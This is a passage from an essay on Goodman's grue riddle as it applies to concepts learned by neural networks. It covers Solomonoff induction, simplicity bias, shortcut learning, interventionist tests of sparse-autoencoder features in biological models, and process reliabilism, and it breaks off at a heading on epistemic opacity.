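This is the invariance theorem. It holds because a program for *V* will also run on *U* if we put an interpreter in front of it, so translation adds at most the length of the interpreter. In the emerald example, the translation is the definition of one pair of colour words in terms of the other, and *c* is about 20.

The choice of language therefore has a bounded effect on total error. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg 2026) gives the general result for a predictor that averages many hypotheses. The loss on each outcome is $-\log_2 q$ bits, where *q* is the probability assigned to that outcome. On any sequence, the predictor's total loss exceeds that of a given hypothesis by at most $-\log_2 w$ bits, where *w* is that hypothesis's initial weight. This bound doesn't grow with the number of predictions.

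For the grue speaker, the green hypothesis has a weight of about $2^{-20}$, so the bound is about 20 bits. The speaker loses nothing before *t*. Then the first emerald of 2030 turns out to be green, an outcome to which the speaker gave a chance of about one in a million, so the speaker loses about 20 bits. This observation rules out the grue hypothesis, and the speaker predicts green from then on. The bound holds, but the entire loss it allows comes from the one prediction that was in dispute.

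Twenty bits is also a small constant. If two languages differ by 2,000 bits, the theorem allows up to 100 mistakes of this size and doesn't determine when they happen. A forecaster who cares only about the average over millions of predictions can ignore them, but a doctor who uses a new concept to decide how to treat the next patient could make one of them on that patient.

Sterkenburg points out that the order in which we fix the languages and the data also matters. If we fix two languages and let the data grow, the difference in complexity per symbol shrinks towards zero. But if we fix one sequence and then choose the languages, the difference "can be literally anything". A scientist with one collection of data and a choice of vocabularies is in the second situation.

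A sensible language does not remove the problem entirely. Hutter notes that at step *t* the Solomonoff predictor gives a wrong symbol a probability of at least about $2^{-K(t)}$, which is comparatively large when *t* is easy to describe. After 999,999 zeros, the predictor therefore gives a little extra weight to a grue-like hypothesis in which the symbol changes at exactly the millionth step.

### Attempts to fix the language

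Hutter calls identifying "natural" universal computers the most important open problem in the field, and probably the hardest. If there were one right language, *c* would not matter. Philosophers have instead looked for the right language by asking what makes a basic predicate good.

Peter Gärdenfors proposed in 1990 that natural properties correspond to convex regions in a space of qualities. A region is convex if it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points. Suppose one axis is the wavelength of the light from a stone and the other is the date the stone was first examined. A green stone (530 nanometres) first examined in 2021 is grue, and so is a blue stone (470 nanometres) first examined in 2031. A stone of 482 nanometres first examined in 2029 lies four-fifths of the way along the line between them. It is blue but was first examined before *t*, so it isn't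 grue. Grue is therefore not convex, although green is.

One objection is that a grue speaker would draw different axes. With grueness on one axis and the date on the other, green becomes the broken region. Gärdenfors needs a reason to prefer his axes. Human perception might provide one, but that reason doesn't apply to concepts that people can't perceive.

Convexity is also too easy a test for a network's concepts to pass. The set of points where $\phi^{\top}h(x)$ exceeds a cut-off is always convex in the network's latent space, so "vorn" passes, and so does every other direction with a cut-off. The test excludes "norv" if we add the date as an extra axis, but it still doesn't favour any of the infinitely many directions over the others. The vorn region might also be in separate pieces if we plotted the same samples by ordinary mineral properties.

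Scorzato keeps convexity but restricts it to quantities that a scientist can measure directly. The argument starts from a trick that defeats most definitions of simplicity. For any theory, one can define a new symbol Ξ so that all the laws together amount to "Ξ = 0", which is a single, very short law. If every logically equivalent rewording counts, every theory is therefore equally simple.

Scorzato answers that a rewording must also be *empirically* equivalent, meaning that scientists can measure the same things with the same precision in both versions. A direct measurement gives a central value with a convex range of error around it. A single thermometer reading, for example, does not give "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1 degrees". The complexity of a theory is then the length of its assumptions in the shortest logically and empirically equivalent version, and those assumptions must include a list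 of what is directly measurable.

Suppose a jeweller measures an emerald's colour very close to *t*, with a small uncertainty about the time. The result is one small box in terms of green and blue. In terms of grue and bleen, the box splits in two, because the part before *t* falls among the grue values and the part after it among the bleen values. This breaks the symmetry between green and grue, since a grue speaker must either draw one large box around both parts, which loses accuracy, or add another measurable quantity to the theory, which makes it longer.

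In a more everyday version of the argument, someone hands the jeweller a tray of green emeralds years after *t*, without any record of when people first examined them. The jeweller can see that they are green but can't tell whether they are grue.

Scorzato argues that we can choose which words are logically basic but not what our instruments can measure. A colorimeter with a hidden clock doesn't detect grue directly, because it still measures colour and time separately, and a true grue detector would need new laws of physics. This is the strongest part of the proposal, because nobody can get around the constraint by inventing a word. But our knowledge of what instruments measure comes from induction. We assume that a colorimeter will respond to light after *t* as it did before, and a committed grue speaker would describe its past behaviour differently.

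Scorzato would probably accept this, since a solution to Goodman's riddle doesn't have to guarantee that predictions will succeed. But someone deciding whether to rely on "vorn" wants to know whether the next vorn sample will dissolve.

The restriction to measurement suggests checking how much a sample's score on the vorn direction changes when the spectrometer's readings vary within their small margin of error. If the score barely changes, we can treat it as a fairly precise measurement. If it swings from one end of the scale to the other, any theory that uses "vorn" will be short to state but inaccurate.

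Another reply to Goodman comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how the resources a task requires grow with its size. Changing the vocabulary lengthens a theory by at most a modest amount, because a grue speaker can define "green" once and reuse the definition. So the choice between green and grue matters less as theories get larger. Expressive power, such as whether a language allows unlimited nesting of expressions, makes a large difference.

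Adding 20 bits to a 10,000-bit theory makes it only 0.2% longer, but the prior odds depend on the difference in bits. The grue speaker therefore still prefers the wrong theory by a million to one, and is still surprised by the first emerald after *t*.

### Does Solomonoff's theory support Occam's razor?

All these proposals assume that, in the right language, shorter hypotheses deserve more trust. Solomonoff's predictor favours short programs and succeeds on every computable pattern, which seems to prove the assumption, but Sterkenburg argues that the success does not come from the preference for short programs.

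The bound on total loss holds for any hypothesis with positive weight *w*, whether or not the weights follow program length. One could give grue hypotheses the largest weights and still guarantee success in the long run, with different constants. Some preference is unavoidable in the sense that most hypotheses on an infinite list must get very little weight, because the weights can't add up to more than 1. But the theorem doesn't determine which hypotheses get the most. Sterkenburg also shows that one can define the same family of predictors without using coin-toss programs, which removes the link to short descriptions.

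Another difficulty with using the theory as a guide goes back to a 1963 argument by Hilary Putnam. No computable predictor eventually succeeds on every computable sequence. For any computable predictor, we can construct a sequence by computing its probabilities for 0 and 1 at each step and choosing a next symbol to which it gave a probability of at most one half. This sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it. Solomonoff's predictor avoids this problem only because it is not computable.

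Solomonoff prediction is uncomputable, so its defenders treat it as an ideal to approximate. Sterkenburg replies that any computable method counts as an approximation for *some* choice of universal computer, including a method that projects grue. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) adds that the two standard defences conflict. Defenders answer the worry about language by appealing to agreement in the long run, and the worry about computability by using an approximation. They can't give both answers, because no computable approximation has the same long-run behaviour as the ideal.

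### No free lunch

Machine-learning researchers came across Goodman's problem independently in the 1990s, in a group of results called the no-free-lunch theorems. Suppose minerals differ in three yes-or-no properties, so there are eight possible types, and a learner has seen whether five of them dissolve. The other three types have eight possible combinations of outcomes, and any prediction about one of these types is right in exactly four of them. Averaged over all eight combinations, every learner, even an elaborate neural network, scores 50% on unseen types, the same as random guessing.

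Lauc (2018), in *How Gruesome are the No-free-lunch Theorems for Machine Learning?*, argues that the no-free-lunch theorem is a version of Goodman's problem, though researchers often describe it as a mathematical version of Hume's. The proof pairs each concept *C* that a learner gets right with a concept *C′* that agrees with *C* on all the training data and reverses it everywhere else, so any gain on *C* is an equal loss on *C′*. Goodman constructed "grue" from "green" in the same way. Lauc adds that the theorem shows we can learn too much from the data, rather than nothing, because the same data support every continuation equally well.

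Lauc is right about the construction, which explains why more data of the same kind don't help. But the connection with Hume has some basis. Someone who denies that we have any reason to favour *C* over *C′* can use the theorem to argue that we have no reason to expect anything in particular, which is close to Hume's argument.

The theorem depends on counting every possible concept equally, which nobody has to do. Lauc notes that the result fails for nearly all restricted sets of concepts, but any restriction is an assumption about the world or the task. According to *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023), a learning method can be justified only relative to a set of assumptions.

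There is one kind of simplicity that provably helps. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain that in classical learning theory it belongs to the whole class of hypotheses a learner may choose from. If the class contains |*H*| hypotheses, and the learner picks one that fits *m* random examples perfectly, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* its error rate on new cases is at most

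$$\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}.$$

With 1,000 hypotheses, 1,000 examples and *δ* = 0.01, the error rate is at most about 1.2%. This bound doesn't depend on how complicated each hypothesis is, so 1,000 bizarre, grue-like hypotheses get the same guarantee as 1,000 sensible ones, as long as we choose them before seeing the data.

The theorem's guarantee covers only new cases drawn the same way as the old ones, so, like a test on held-out emeralds, it can't distinguish green from grue. It gives us good reason to trust a hypothesis within the range we sampled, but not in 2031 or at another hospital.

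### Networks favour simple functions

Modern networks can represent so many functions that the guarantee is useless. Zhang and colleagues showed this in 2017 by training networks on photographs with random labels, which the networks learned almost perfectly. The same networks generalized well when trained on the correct labels. Training somehow finds functions that work on new photographs, out of all those that fit the correctly labelled ones.

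Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied a case small enough to analyse in detail. Their networks took seven binary inputs and gave a yes-or-no answer, so there were 128 possible input combinations and $2^{128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, possible functions. To see what the networks tended to compute before training, the researchers drew 100 million random settings of the weights and recorded the function each produced. They measured a function's complexity by writing its 128 answers in a row and applying a standard compression method.

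If every function were equally likely, nearly all the results would be complex, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. But in the usual kind of network, the probability of any one function roughly halved with each extra bit. The two effects cancelled out, so simple functions turned up about as often as complex ones. The probabilities of individual functions varied over about 38 orders of magnitude.

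The researchers then trained networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit the training half perfectly. A learner that picked one of these at random did no better than chance, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies. The networks did much better when the target function was simple.

To test whether the simplicity bias was responsible, Mingard and colleagues weakened it by starting from more widely spread weights (a standard deviation of 8 instead of 1) in networks that used tanh as their activation function (the non-linear step in each layer). The weakened networks generalized significantly worse on simple targets, because their bias was too weak to offset the huge number of complex functions. This was true even though they were still about $10^{25}$ times more likely to produce one of the simplest functions than an average one. Both kinds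 of network did badly on very complex targets. The change in starting weights may have had other effects too, but this experiment is better evidence than a correlation between simplicity and success.

Later work reaches similar conclusions. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) presents evidence that simple functions occupy most of the space of possible weights, so even a random search would find them fairly soon. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) concludes that the common practice of keeping a network's weights small already acts as a strong preference for short programs.

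These results make it less likely that a network will learn an arbitrary grue-like function when a simple one fits. They don't show that simple functions are the ones that generalize in the world. Mingard and colleagues chose the target functions, and the bias toward simplicity helped when those targets were simple. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual function with good generalization, and they argue that the label "Occam's razor" obscures this missing connection. We still need an explanation of why simple functions suit real data.

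### When the shortest description is a shortcut

Simple concepts sometimes fail to generalize. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) describes networks trained on collages in which one tile showed a handwritten digit and another a small photograph, and either tile could be used to predict the label. Networks with the usual activation function relied mostly on the digits, which are easier to tell apart than the photographs. If the digits had matched the labels only by coincidence in the training data, such a network would fail on new data where they no longer matched.

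*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-part code to predict when this will happen. The total description length includes the hypothesis, stated once, and the labels of all *N* training examples, encoded using that hypothesis. A learner that minimizes this total therefore favors short hypotheses when *N* is small and more accurate ones when *N* is large.

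Suppose a network learns to distinguish water birds from land birds in photographs. It could rely on the background, on the bird's anatomy, or on the anatomy plus subtle clues to where the photographer was standing:

| What the network relies on | Bits to state it | Bits per label |
|---|---|---|
| Water or land in the background | 50 | 0.5 |
| The bird's anatomy | 500 | 0.2 |
| Anatomy plus clues to the location | 5,000 | 0.1 |

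With these invented numbers, the background gives the shortest total description for up to 1,500 photographs, and anatomy gives the shortest from there to 45,000. Beyond 45,000, combining anatomy with location gives the shortest, because some sites have more water birds than others. Only the solution that uses anatomy alone would work reliably at a new site.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on networks that had to tell whether a digit in an image was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour was a simple but unreliable clue, and a watermark from a large bank of random patterns was a complicated one. They report that the networks moved from one solution to the next as an ideal compressor would. They call simplicity bias a "double-edged sword" because it can lead a network to an unreliable shortcut or keep it away from an unreliable complicated clue.

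Giving the shortest description of the available data is only moderate evidence that a concept such as "vorn" can be trusted for induction, because "has the museum lamp's faint line" might well be shorter than any description of the chemistry. More spectra from the same museum would help only if the line sometimes gave the wrong answer there.

### Whose language does a network use?

A function is simple for a network if many settings of its weights produce it, or if small weights are enough to produce it. Which functions are simple depends on how engineers built the network. In the experiments by Mingard and colleagues, spreading out the starting weights changed the bias. In the collage experiments, changing the activation function could steer the network towards either tile. Marty and colleagues note that a learner's basic operations can contain any amount of prior knowledge about a task,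 which changes how long a hypothesis is for that learner.

The coding of the input also matters. If we list the 128 cases in the usual order, the function that repeats the first of the seven inputs gives 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, which compresses very well. If we scramble the codes for the cases, the same function gives an irregular string. Similarly, a spectrum recorded as brightness at each wavelength contains the same information as that spectrum encrypted with a secret cipher, but for any ordinary network, different patterns would be simple in each.

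So a network's simplicity is relative to a language in the way Goodman described, and Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn conclude that the choice of language is part of the assumption. The network's language is neither the mineralogists' nor neutral. But it existed before the samples did, so nobody can tailor it afterwards to make a favourite hypothesis short, as one can by inventing a word like "norv".

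If the network's input contains a spectrum but no date, the network can't compute "norv", so the language excludes that concept. But this doesn't show that dates are irrelevant. If the laboratory replaced its lamp in 2030 and the change affected the spectra, the network couldn't take the date into account. Reversing "vorn" for every spectrum unlike those tested so far gives another rival, which doesn't depend on dates. The network can compute this rival, and only the network's bias makes it unlikely to do so.

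Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn doubt that a claim as general as "the world is simple" explains much about why the bias suits so much real data. They also discuss the possibility that people make the data simple by how they select, measure and arrange them. Scientists design spectrometers to bring out differences that matter in chemistry, so a pattern that is simple in a spectrum has a better than random chance of being chemically important. If people do make the data simple in this way, a network that finds a concept nobody has used may still owe some of its success to human choices about what to record. This explanation would not apply to AlphaZero, which generated its own games, although people did choose the rules of chess and how the program represents the board.

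The difference between languages also affects how a laboratory can break the tie between two networks that group the same mineral samples differently. If both networks have the same design, the laboratory has some reason to prefer the grouping that is simpler for that design. If their activation functions differ, each grouping may be simpler for its own network. The laboratory could then check which design has predicted better on similar minerals in the past, but it would be using past success to choose the language in which it measures simplicity.

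## The experimental view: a concept earns trust when it lets us change things

On the experimental view, we can trust a concept when we can use it to produce effects we planned in advance. It doesn't matter how long people have used the concept or how briefly it can be stated. If a laboratory has two networks that group the same minerals differently, its staff can choose between them by altering a sample and seeing whether it still dissolves, rather than by comparing the networks' descriptions or past scores.

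### Electrons and interventions

Ian Hacking gave the best-known argument of this kind in his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*. Physicists at Stanford were looking for particles with a fraction of an electron's charge by suspending a tiny ball of niobium, changing its charge in small steps and watching how it moved. When Hacking asked how they changed the charge, one said they sprayed the ball with electrons or positrons. Hacking concluded that "if you can spray them then they are real".

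Hacking was convinced that electrons exist because physicists used them as tools to study other things, and built equipment that depended on how electrons behave. Experiments on electrons themselves would not have been enough, since people have also run experiments on things that turned out not to exist. He thought one could believe in electrons without accepting a particular theory of them. By the same standard, the laboratory would have to do more than dissolve vorn samples in acid. It would have to use them to find out about something else, for example to measure the strength of an unknown acid.

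Hacking's argument doesn't apply straightforwardly to machine concepts, because he wanted to show that electrons exist, and nobody doubts that the mineral samples exist. We want to know whether "vorn" is a good way to group the samples, which requires a more exact account of what it is to change one thing by changing another.

James Woodward gave one in *Making Things Happen* (2003). Roughly, *X* causes *Y* if some possible intervention on *X* would change *Y*. An intervention *I* on *X*, with respect to *Y*, has to meet four conditions:

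- *I* causes a change in *X*.
- While *I* is in force, *X* depends only on *I* and not on its usual causes.
- *I* affects *Y*, if at all, only through *X*.
- *I* is not correlated with any other cause of *Y* that acts by a route that bypasses *X*.

A falling barometer predicts storms, for example, but pushing the needle down by hand, which meets all four conditions, doesn't change the weather. The needle's position therefore does not cause storms.

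If the vorn feature responds to the faint line from the museum's lamp, staff could change the vorn scores by recording the same stones under a different lamp, and the stones would dissolve exactly as before. If the feature responds to carbonate, they could mix fine carbonate into samples that have none. The third condition is often the hardest to meet. If staff have to grind the stones to mix in the carbonate, the grinding itself might make them dissolve, so staff should also grind some stones without adding carbonate.

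### A migraine in the forest

Buckner proposes causal control as one way to tell real features from artefacts, which are patterns produced by the method of processing. While living in Germany, Buckner often cycled through a forest where sunlight flickering through the trees brought on a visual migraine aura, a jagged, shimmering arc across the field of vision. The aura occurred nowhere else during that time, so it perfectly predicted that Buckner was riding through that forest on a sunny day, but it was not a feature of the forest. Medication might have removed the aura without changing the forest.

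Buckner applies the test to the interaction fingerprints that networks may use to predict how proteins fold. If a network could predict what concentration of chaperone molecules would produce a chosen fold, and chemists got that fold by using it, this would be strong evidence that the fingerprints are not mere artefacts.

As it stands, though, the test would also reject barometers. Moving a barometer's needle doesn't change the weather, and covering a measles rash doesn't cure the disease, but the needle and the rash are both reliable signs, and we are right to predict from them. Intervening on a feature tests whether it is a cause, so to test whether it is a reliable sign, we have to intervene on what it is supposed to indicate. For example, we could lower the air pressure in a sealed chamber and see whether the needle falls.

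The aura would pass such a test as a sign of flickering light, because a screen between the cyclist and the trees would prevent the aura. It would fail as a sign of that particular forest, because a flickering lamp in Berlin could also trigger it. So an intervention can show what a feature is a sign of, and therefore where predictions based on it are likely to be wrong.

Buckner also acknowledges that requiring control may be too strict. Some sciences may have to make do with patterns that hold across many situations.

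### Changing the network and changing the world

Many experiments on machine concepts change only the network. Researchers alter an activation and see what happens to the output, as Schut and colleagues did when they amplified concept vectors in AlphaZero. This can show that the network uses a feature, but not that the feature tracks anything outside the network, because nothing outside has changed. A network that relied on the museum's lamp would pass this test, since raising its vorn activation would make it predict that a sample dissolves.

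Recent work of this kind often uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations *x* as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i.$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction for feature *i*, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is present, and *b* is a constant. Training keeps nearly all the $f_i$ at zero for any one input, which helps separate features that the layer holds in superposition.

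*InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) applied this method to ESM-2, a model that learns to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences. Some of the resulting features respond to glycine where it recurs at every third position, as it does in collagen. Simon and Zou gave the model a short sequence with one visible glycine and a hidden amino acid three places later. Raising one of these features at the visible glycine alone made the model give glycine a higher probability at both positions. Altering features that respond to any glycine changed the prediction only at the altered position. So the model uses the periodic features to continue the pattern, but nobody made a protein to see what the pattern does.

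Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, object that interpretability research is "about interpreting the model, not the world". The difference is especially clear in work on Geneformer, a network trained on gene activity in about 30 million cells. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, extracted 82,525 features from Geneformer and found that 52.4% of them matched something in databases of known biology. Kendiukhov then set 50 well-labelled features to zero, one at a time, and measured how much the network's predictions changed. For the median feature, the change was 2.36 times as large for genes that fitted the label as for other genes. Geneformer therefore uses these features roughly as their labels suggest.

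Kendiukhov then compared the features with data from experiments in which biologists had turned down individual genes in living cells. Some of those genes produce transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. If the features captured this control, turning down a factor should affect the features for its target genes in particular. That happened for only 3 of 48 factors. Using autoencoders trained on cells from several tissues raised the number to 5, so the choice of training cells explained little of the failure.

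A companion study, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026), reached a similar result. Kendiukhov switched off 120 of Geneformer's features one at a time and found 52,116 substantial effects on features in later layers. Some of these links looked like textbook biology, such as one from DNA repair to the DNA damage response. But when checked against the gene experiments, the direction of the effect was right only 56.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Kendiukhov concludes that the network learned which genes tend to be active together, not which genes control which.

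The features may still be good for some inductions. Genes that are active together in millions of cells will probably be active together in the next cell of the same type. But the features would be a poor guide to what happens when a drug blocks one of those genes.

### Features that match no label

The features most likely to belong to M − H are those that match no human label. These are the large majority in InterPLM, where fewer than 20% of features across layers match concepts in Swiss-Prot, a database of protein annotations, though up to 2,548 features match in a single layer. When Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights, no features matched the biological concepts, so the matches depend on what the model learned. *RumiFold* (2026), which presents a language model that folds proteins, reports labels for 21.3% of the features in one protein model and calls them "descriptions and not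 causal tests".

A feature without a label could reflect unknown biology, a gap in the database or nothing of interest. Even well-labelled features can point to something new. One of InterPLM's features marks a position in a known protein pattern called the Nudix box. It was strongly active on a protein for which Swiss-Prot lists no Nudix box, but another database does list one. The feature had correctly predicted a database entry, though for a pattern that biologists already knew. Another feature suggested where certain bacterial enzymes bind other molecules, but Simon and Zou say that these sites still need to be validated.

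*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes a feature in Evo 2, a model trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. The feature responds to prophages, which are stretches of viral DNA inside bacterial genomes. It seemed to go beyond existing annotations, because it was also active in regions that the detection program geNomad had not flagged, some of which contained genes typical of prophages. The feature also responded to CRISPR spacers, short pieces of DNA that bacteria store after exposure to a virus, even when the researchers scrambled the spacers' sequences. They take this as a sign that Evo 2 associates spacers with viruses and has not merely memorized viral sequences. But it also means that the feature can be active where there is no viral DNA.

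*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested the same feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. The feature picked out the prophages cleanly in some genomes and was noisy in others. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, it scored 0.636, a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and geNomad scored about 0.79. Where the feature and geNomad disagree, geNomad is probably right more often.

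Some protein features have been checked against real interventions. Hou, Liu and Shen (2025), in *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, used 177 sets of experiments in which biologists had mutated proteins and measured the effects. One feature of a larger version of ESM-2 tended to be more active at positions where mutations mattered more, with a moderate median correlation of 0.36. The researchers picked this feature out of 40,960 because it did well.

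They then used stability measurements from about 290 protein domains (parts of proteins that fold on their own) to select 1,404 features related to stability. They used these features to predict how mutations would affect the stability of about 120 other domains, none closely similar to those used for selection. The median correlation with the measurements was 0.61, compared with 0.43 for ESM-2 itself across all the domains. This is good evidence that the selected features contain information about how changing a protein affects it. But the evidence supports the features as a group, not each one individually, and Hou and colleagues evaluated their own more stable designs only by computer.

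None of these studies started with a feature with no human label and then altered what it responds to, either in a test tube or in a living cell. Doing so would be the most direct experimental test of a concept in M − H.

### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

Blood contains fragments of DNA from dead cells. The company Prima Mente trained a model called Pleiades on DNA and the chemical marks attached to it, then built a classifier on top of the model that detects Alzheimer's disease from these fragments. The data came from 81 people, about half of whom had a diagnosis. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026) describes how researchers from both companies looked for what the classifier relies on. Nine features accounted for most of its performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with the length of the fragments. The researchers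 had expected the classifier to rely on methylation, one of the chemical marks.

The researchers then built a much simpler model from fragment lengths alone. They started with 2,478 measurements and kept the 11 that were selected in at least 90 of 100 random resamplings of the training data. They tested the model on 25 people from a separate cohort and report an AUROC of 0.78. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person, so guessing would give 0.5. A model based on methylation scored 0.55. With only 25 people, the 95% intervals are wide (0.56 to 0.95 for fragment length and 0.29 to 0.79 for methylation), so it is far from certain that length is the better marker.

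Fragment length is a familiar quantity, and only its hypothesized link to Alzheimer's disease is new. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page calls this "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. The research report is more careful, and acknowledges that fragment length may predict the diagnosis only because it correlates with something else, such as how the data were collected. For example, if one clinic let its blood samples stand for longer, the DNA in them might break up differently.

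Changing the length of the DNA fragments in a patient's blood presumably wouldn't improve their memory, but that wouldn't be evidence against the marker, just as failing to change the weather by moving a barometer's needle isn't evidence against barometers. A better test would be to split one person's blood sample and store the portions for different periods, to see whether handling alone changes the 11 measurements. Researchers could also induce Alzheimer's-like damage in cultured neurons and check whether the DNA they release changes in length as predicted. Goodfire leaves such experiments for later.

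### When a design works

Some AI designs have already passed tests in living cells. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026) describes how researchers trained the Evo 2 model further on thousands of genomes similar to that of ΦX174, a virus with 11 genes that infects bacteria, and then used it to write new ones. Of the 285 designs they tested, 16 multiplied and inhibited the target bacteria without affecting unrelated strains. That is less than 6%, but random DNA of the same length would practically never produce a working virus.

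In another experiment, the researchers tried to control which stretches of DNA are open, meaning that a cell's machinery can reach them. They designed DNA whose open and closed stretches would spell "ARC" and "EVO2" in Morse code. Collaborators synthesized it and inserted it into mouse stem cells, where the measured pattern closely matched the predicted one, with AUROCs between 0.92 and 0.95. The researchers had less success with a harder task, designing DNA that would be open to different degrees in two human cell lines. Only 4 of 24 designs produced more than a twofold difference.

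These results show that the design methods can work, but not which concepts are responsible. For the Morse code, Evo 2 proposed pieces of DNA 128 letters long. According to Brixi and colleagues, two other networks, Enformer and Borzoi, then predicted how open each piece would be, and the search kept the most promising ones. The features from the sparse autoencoder did not guide the search. Any concepts that made the pattern possible may well be inside Enformer and Borzoi, and the experiment doesn't identify them.

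A plan can succeed even when the concept behind it is wrong. People once believed that bad air from marshes caused malaria. They drained marshes, and malaria declined because the mosquitoes that spread it had fewer places to breed. In Woodward's terms, draining a marsh is not a proper intervention on the air, since it also affects malaria through the mosquitoes.

A defender of the experimental view can answer this with a controlled comparison. Suppose biochemists credit a pattern of 40 amino acids with making proteins tolerate heat. They could make 100 proteins with the pattern and 100 that are as similar as possible but lack it. If 60 with the pattern tolerate heat and only 5 without it do, the pattern deserves much of the credit. If the numbers are 60 and 58, the proteins tolerate heat for some other reason.

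In practice, nobody can remove such a pattern without changing something else. Replacing amino acids may change a protein's charge and shape, along with many of the network's other features. Breaking the pattern in several different ways would help, because the replacements are unlikely to share the same side effect. Hacking could accept some remaining uncertainty, since he thought we could be sure that electrons exist without having the right theory of them. That uncertainty matters more for a machine concept, because we want to know whether to predict with this grouping or a slightly different one.

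### Where nobody can intervene

Astronomers can't move a planet or reheat a star, yet many of their predictions are excellent. Hacking accepted much of what this implies for his view, and in a 1989 article on gravitational lenses he argued for a modest anti-realism about astrophysics. Many people would sooner give up his criterion than accept that conclusion.

Two cases from spectroscopy suggest a compromise. In 1868 astronomers noticed a yellow line in the Sun's spectrum that matched no known element, much as a feature can match no known label. They attributed it to a new element, helium, which William Ramsay found on Earth in 1895. Astronomers also attributed some green lines from nebulae to a new element, "nebulium", but in 1927 Ira Bowen traced them to oxygen in extremely thin gas.

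Both sets of lines kept appearing in the same kinds of object, so astronomers could predict where they would appear next without intervening on anything. In that limited sense both patterns were projectible. Astronomers correctly identified what the yellow line was a sign of but misidentified the green ones, and they could not have learned this by seeing the same lines again. Scientists confirmed helium in the laboratory and ruled out nebulium using physics based on laboratory work.

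Woodward's definition is also less restrictive than Hacking's, because an intervention doesn't have to be a human action. A solar eclipse cuts off sunlight along a strip of the Earth for reasons unrelated to that day's weather, so it is a fairly clean test of how sunlight affects air temperature. Astronomers and geologists can look for natural experiments like this.

A network trained to predict may never need concepts that let us change things. Posner and colleagues describe work by Vafa and colleagues in which networks predicted the paths of planets accurately but failed to learn Newtonian mechanics. Newton's laws apply to pendulums and falling weights as well as planets, so people could test them on Earth. If a network's substitute for those laws works only for orbits, we may have no way to test it on Earth.

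### Generalizing from the experiment

Suppose the laboratory mixes carbonate into 200 ground samples, leaves another 200 as they are, and finds that only those with carbonate dissolve. All 400 tests took place before *t*. They support "carbonate makes samples dissolve", but they fit "carbonate makes samples dissolve before *t* and protects them afterwards" equally well. The experiment adds more examined cases, but someone still has to generalize from them.

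Woodward's definition doesn't remove the difficulty, because it depends on what *would* happen under an intervention, and for Goodman that question is part of the riddle. In Goodman's view, anyone who solves the riddle by appealing to counterfactuals, natural kinds or natural laws has conceded that he was right, as Hyder (2021) notes in *Naturalism, pragmatism and historical epistemology*.

The experimental view, like every other view in this debate, has trouble with rival hypotheses that differ from the preferred one only after some future date. But experiments help with rivals that people might seriously believe, such as that a feature responds to the museum's lamp, to common descent or to the way a clinic stores blood. Such a rival can fit all the data anyone has collected. An experimenter can create a case that separates it from the preferred hypothesis instead of waiting for one, for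 example by recording the same stone under a new lamp.

Experiments can also give a concept the kind of record that Goodman asked for. A laboratory could build one in months by designing and testing hundreds of proteins around one unfamiliar pattern. Evo 2's designers did not single out any of its features in this way, so their successes add nothing to the record of those features.

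## The reliabilist view: trusting a process whose reasoning nobody can follow

Evo 2's designers did not find out which features made some of the viruses work, but they could count how many of their designs worked. On the reliabilist view, a count like this can be enough, because we can be justified in believing the results of a process that is usually right, even if nobody can follow how it reaches them. Because the network is usually right about vorn samples, a laboratory could then expect the next one to dissolve without knowing what the samples have in common.

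### Goldman's proposal

The philosopher Alvin Goldman set out this view, called process reliabilism, in 1979. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to yield true beliefs. Goldman compared ways of forming beliefs that people regard as faulty, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization, with ways they regard as sound, such as perception, memory and good reasoning. The faulty ones often lead to error and the sound ones usually lead to the truth, and he concluded that this difference determines whether a belief is justified. On his theory, the believer doesn't have to know how the process works, or even that it is reliable. A child who sees a dog can be justified in believing that a dog is there without knowing how vision works.

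In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) extend reliabilism to computer simulations and call the result computational reliabilism. If someone believes a result because a reliable simulation produced it, the belief is justified. They borrow Goldman's example of an espresso machine to show why reliability matters beyond the current result. A good cup today makes a good cup tomorrow more likely if the machine is reliable, but not if a bad machine made it by luck.

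Durán and Formanek also make one change to reliabilism. Because scientists have to defend their methods, a researcher who vouches for a simulation must have reasons to think that the ways of testing it are reliable. They name four sources of support: checks of the program against its equations and against measurements, agreement among differently built models, the past record of similar methods, and expert knowledge. Each source needs support of its own. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated is worthless if it places the first residents with a faulty random-number generator. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of reliable processes ends.

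### Epistemic opacity

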